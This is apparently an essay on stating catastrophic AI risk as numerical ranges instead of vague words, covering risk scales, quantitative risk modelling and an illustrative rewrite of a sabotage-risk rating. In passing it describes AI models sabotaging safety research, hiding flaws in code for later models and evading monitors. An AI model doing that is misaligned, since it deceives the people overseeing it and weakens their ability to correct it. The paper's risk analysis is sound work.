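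Wisakanto and colleagues give everyday examples for each level to help assessors, but several are in the wrong place. They put four of a kind in poker between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, but the chance in a five-card deal is about 1 in 4,200. A straight flush, at about 1 in 72,000, appears one level too high. Rolling a double six three times in a row appears between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, although its chance is 1 in 46,656. The scale also has no level between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so the one-in-a-billion standard for aircraft does not fit on it. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they suggest that intuition is unreliable for placing a risk on such a scale.

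Ritchie (2005), in *The Improbability Scale*, proposed a simpler version for scientists who write for the public. The scale value is the number of tenfold steps below certainty:

IS = −log₁₀(p)

A 1-in-a-million chance scores 6. In 2000, the head of NASA put the chance of a major failure on a space shuttle flight at 1 in 200, which scores 2.3, and set a near-term goal of 1 in 10,000, which scores 4. People can add the scores of independent events to get the score for all of them happening. Having a birthday tomorrow scores 2.6 and being struck by lightning this year scores 5.4, so being struck on one's birthday this year scores 8.

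These scores are easy to remember but easy to misread. On Ritchie's scale, a rise from 2.3 to 4 looks like less than a doubling of safety, but the chance has fallen by a factor of 50. The two scales also run in opposite directions. A score of 6 means 1 in a million on Ritchie's scale, while level 6 means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 on the scale used by Wisakanto and colleagues. Anyone who publishes such a score should print the odds beside it.

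### Numerical limits and risk models

Koessler and colleagues want regulators to set numerical limits on the risk from advanced AI. Their examples include the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

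A numerical limit sets how much risk society will accept, rather than estimating what will happen. But it would push companies towards publishing upper bounds, because they would have to argue that their risk is below the limit. It would also define "acceptable", which is now even vaguer than "very low". For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that different industries and countries accept range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

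AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls these capability thresholds a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) says the thresholds differ so much between companies that outsiders struggle to compare them or verify whether a model has crossed one. Koessler and colleagues would keep capability thresholds and use numerical risk limits to help set them. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model.

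Someone still has to produce the estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a method that ends in claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages". They split each scenario into parts:

risk = how often someone starts the sequence × chance that every step succeeds × harm if it does

Experts give a best guess and a range for each part, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations to show how uncertain the result is. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyber-attacks. Nine security experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one scenario, and language models supplied estimates for other scenarios.

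Murray and colleagues argue that such claims are easier to prove wrong than a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase harm. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from cyber-attacks and the yearly totals barely move, the modellers know the model needs fixing. This argument works well for cyber-attacks, which happen constantly, but less well for catastrophes that have never happened.

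Multiplying guesses can also produce a tiny number that nobody has good reason to believe. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 50%, the chance that someone then misuses it at 1%, and the chance that the misuse causes a disaster at 1 in 1,000. The product is 1 in 200,000. If the first guess should be 100% and the other two are each ten times too low, the true chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000, which is 200 times the estimate.

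The nuclear industry has used this kind of calculation since a 1975 American study of reactor safety. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why it transfers badly to AI. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do the same for a general-purpose AI system. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by companies, but the field has not agreed on what that is.

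Past records can sometimes provide an upper bound on a risk without a model of every step. Murray and colleagues mention the lack of biological attacks in recent years. By the rule of three, 30 years without a certain kind of attack would put its chance below about 10% a year, if conditions stayed the same. AI may be changing those conditions, and even if it isn't, a 10% bound doesn't justify calling the risk "very low".

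The physicist Max Tegmark has called for AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of superintelligent AI, PC Gamer reports. A single percentage would let outsiders compare companies, but only if every company used the same definition of losing control and the same time period. It would also hide whether a company's estimate was based on strong evidence or a guess.

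### Asteroids, lightning and confidence

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has compared extinction risk from AI with the background risk from asteroids. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell testified in December 2025 that humanity would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. That is roughly 1% a year, about a million times Russell's figure.

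Russell's comparison works because it includes a number and a period. It concerns how much risk people should accept, and Russell doubted that anyone could reliably put a percentage on the actual risk. A company that wrote "about as likely as an asteroid strike" would need to specify the size of the asteroid and the number of years.

Lightning is an even less reliable comparison. Ritchie puts an American's chance of being struck at 1 in 280,000 a year, while Wisakanto and colleagues put a random person's chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. At Ritchie's rate, the chance of being struck over 80 years is about 1 in 3,500, while the lifetime chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. "As unlikely as lightning" could therefore refer to chances that differ by a factor of thousands.

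Stating confidence separately from probability helps readers know whether a number came from a million tests or from a discussion in a meeting. Anthropic separated the two in its February rating for new kinds of weapons. The label "low confidence" can mislead, because readers may take it to mean that the event is improbable. A sentence that describes the evidence, such as "We have no test of this", is harder to misread that way.

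### Rewriting "very low but not negligible"

In February 2026, Anthropic used this phrase to describe the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 would substantially enable a catastrophe. The version below keeps the structure of Anthropic's argument, but every probability, date, death toll and count in it is invented for illustration.

> *The figures in this example are illustrative.* We estimate a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 that sabotage by this model between March and August 2026 will lead to a disaster that kills at least a million people by the end of 2035. We count only disasters that would not have happened without the sabotage. Eight of our ten assessors gave figures in this range, one gave 1 in 200, and one gave 1 in a million. The evidence for this range is weak because no such disaster has happened, so we relied on judgment. We found no sign that the model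 has dangerous goals, and we think it would struggle to carry out a long plan in secret. But we have not tested our automatic monitors from end to end, and they do not cover our customers' use of the model. We expect to confirm no more than two deliberate attempts at sabotage inside the company by the end of August. If we confirm a third, or if the model starts doing critical safety research without frequent human review, we will publish a new range within 30 days.

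Defining the event took the most work. Anthropic's report describes eight ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as secretly weakening safety research or hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit. None of them kills anyone directly, so the rewrite needs one period for the sabotage and a later deadline for the disaster. It also needs a rule about cause, such as that the disaster would not have happened without the sabotage. Courts use this test, and Koessler and colleagues suggest it for AI.

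If the disaster killed exactly a million people, a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 would imply an expected toll of 10 to 1,000 deaths, which readers could weigh against the model's benefits.

Anthropic wrote that its rating applied to both marginal and absolute risk. The absolute risk is probably higher because it involves more models. The rewrite covers only the marginal risk, so a full report would need a second range for the absolute risk.

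Anthropic itself raised the doubts about monitoring in the second paragraph, but it disclosed them only in the body of its report, not in the summary table. In a separate review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's rating but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Listing the evidence with a rating would let readers see such a change in confidence even when the range stayed the same.

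The last paragraph of the rewrite forecasts confirmed sabotage attempts because nobody can check the main estimate for years, while this forecast could be proved wrong within six months. Even if the true chance of the disaster were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 999 in 1,000 chance that it didn't happen. A company could keep the count of sabotage attempts low by looking less hard, so an outsider should do the counting or inspect the monitoring.

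A company that states a risk as a number can also work out in advance how far a surprise should move its estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating experts' probabilities as degrees of belief and updating them as evidence arrives. If a company starts at 1 in 10,000 and then sees an incident that would be 20 times as likely if the danger were real, its estimate should rise to about 1 in 500 by Bayes' rule. A company that had only called the risk "very low" could leave that label unchanged after the same incident.

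### Rewriting a chatbot's answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Is a giant asteroid going to wipe us out?" and it answers, "That's extremely unlikely, but it can't be ruled out." The user learns almost nothing, because both halves of the answer would be true at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in a billion. A better answer might be:

> An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs will almost certainly not hit Earth in your lifetime. The chance is roughly 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million each year, or about 1 to 8 in a million over the next 80 years. These are rough long-run averages. Smaller asteroids hit more often, and one could destroy a city without threatening humanity.

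The yearly figures come from the scale by Wisakanto and colleagues, and 80 years is an illustrative lifetime. The answer converts the yearly chance to a lifetime chance because the user probably cares about a lifetime and may not think to multiply. It uses "in a million" for both ends of the range, so the larger number means the larger risk. A chatbot that could look up astronomers' latest surveys might give a different figure, since a long-run average doesn't reflect where the large asteroids are now.

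The opening words could still mislead readers, because a word can raise their estimates even with a number beside it. But the user asked a yes-or-no question, and a reply that began with odds might seem evasive. An experiment could settle whether the first sentence helps.

If the same user asked whether AI will wipe us out, the chatbot would have no rate to quote. It could answer:

> Nobody can calculate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate was 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records and 3% among experts. Some leading AI researchers put it at 10% or more. These are personal judgments about something that has never happened, and people have serious reasons for disagreeing about them.

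This answer may worry people more than "very unlikely" would. But leaving out the higher estimates would falsely reassure them, and quoting only those estimates would cause false alarm.

### Objections

A figure such as 0.037% suggests false precision, but a range that covers two orders of magnitude hardly looks like a measurement. Readers given only a word will supply their own number anyway, usually one above 1%. A single round number is more likely than a wide range to seem too precise. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that in an AI lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would a 10% chance of a plane crash. A researcher who means "I have very little idea, and it could easily be this bad" should write that beside the figure.

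The same article describes what companies fear. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, and Hubinger backed it with his estimate of over 10%. Many people then learned that AI researchers discuss such odds. A published number can cause a panic, but these numbers were high, and 1 in 10,000 might have been received differently.

Risk ratings without numbers can also make headlines. Anthropic's sabotage report of February 2026 used only words for its overall rating, and Axios covered it under the headline *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). The article also left out the "very" from the company's rating, giving it as "low, but not negligible". Journalists can drop a caveat from a number too, but "1 in 10,000" is harder to shorten by accident.

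Lawyers may worry more than press officers about publishing a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, because if the disaster happens, victims could use the figure as proof that the company knew of the risk. But vague wording offers limited protection. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) notes that seven families sued AI developers in November 2025 over psychosis and suicide, without needing any published probability of harm. A court may also order a company to hand over its internal estimates.

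The law could make candour less risky for AI companies. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, argues for strict liability, which makes a developer pay for a catastrophe whether or not it was careless. Whether the company had to pay would then depend less on what it knew. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that US law require frontier developers to publish regular risk reports. If the law also required those reports to give probabilities as ranges, no company would stand out for doing so.

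A lab could report only the low end of a range, or shift the whole range down. Koessler and colleagues are concerned about this because a numerical limit gives labs a reason to produce estimates just below it. They suggest using outside assessors and asking different people about different steps. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so neither would know the final figure. A lab should also decide what the two ends of its range mean before collecting estimates, and always publish both.

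An evasive company might publish a range so wide that it could never be wrong, such as 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10. The company would at least be admitting how uncertain it is about the risk. Regulators could reasonably act as if the risk were 1 in 10 until the company had better evidence.

Experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ enormously, partly because the numbers refer to different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of human control or the collapse of civilisation, and that researchers have no standard way to calculate its probability. Axios quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10–20% chance of extinction, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as giving a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hinton and Amodei may therefore disagree more or less than their figures suggest.

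Even when experts mean the same event, averaging can hide their disagreement. Suppose three experts give 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 300, nearly all of it from the first expert's estimate. Their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 10,000. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. That is a good way to describe what experts think, but anyone calculating expected deaths who treats the three experts as equally likely to be right should use 1 in 300. A company should therefore publish the individual estimates, so that readers can see the disagreement and choose the average that suits their purpose.

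One wording may not suit both regulators and the public. A regulator needs the assumptions behind each step, but these would overwhelm most other readers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different audiences get different amounts of detail. The short version could drift from the long one, as the wording did in Anthropic's first sabotage report. Copying the event, period and range word for word into every version would prevent that.

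### A trial to choose between them

Researchers could compare the six wordings in the table and the combined statement used in the rewrites in a randomised trial of about 7,000 adults, with 1,000 assigned to each. Groups of that size would usually be enough to detect a difference of about six percentage points in the share of people misled.

Each person would read about three disasters, with chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million over ten years. The researchers would invent the disasters, so they would know the right answers. Professional writers would choose the phrases for the group that sees only words, because the trial would prove little if those phrases were badly chosen.

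Half of each group would then estimate each chance on a logarithmic scale, first picking a power of ten, from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 10 billion, and then narrowing it. "Zero" and "I can't tell" would be separate options, so that nobody had to choose the middle of the scale to express ignorance. The other half would fill in X in "1 in X", which would show whether the scale itself affected the answers.

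The researchers would measure each answer's error in orders of magnitude, as in the round-trip test for language models. They would count an error above +1 as a false alarm, and an error below −1 or an answer of zero as false reassurance. They should report the two separately. If half the readers gave answers 1,000 times too high and half gave answers 1,000 times too low, the average error would be zero even though the wording had misled everyone. They should also measure each answer's distance from the intended chance rather than check whether it falls in the published range, since a wider range would be less informative but score better on that check.

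A reader might write down the right number without understanding it, so the trial should also have participants make a decision. They could play an official who has the money to prevent only one of two disasters. The first has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people, or 10 expected deaths. The second has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing 10 million, or 100 expected deaths. Each participant would see the chances in their group's wording and earn a small bonus for choosing to prevent the disaster with more expected deaths. Someone who read only "very unlikely" and "extremely unlikely" could not tell whether the difference in probability outweighed the difference in deaths.

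Another task would test whether readers notice weak evidence. They would see two risks with the same estimate, one based on 300,000 realistic tests and the other on the opinions of five experts, and choose which to investigate further. To test how easily people can check a statement later, the researchers would show a new group the statement and what happened next, and ask whether it had been accurate. If the group split evenly, the statement was too vague to check. Journalists and chatbots could also summarise each statement, because many readers will only see a summary.

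Before collecting any data, the researchers would have to decide how to weigh false reassurance against false alarm. For a catastrophe, they might reject any wording that falsely reassured more than 15% of readers (an illustrative limit), then choose the remaining wording that led to the most correct decisions. For the side effects of a useful drug, false alarm may do more harm, because patients who overestimate a tiny risk may stop taking the medicine. The researchers could therefore use the same trial to recommend one wording for a lab's risk report and another for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.
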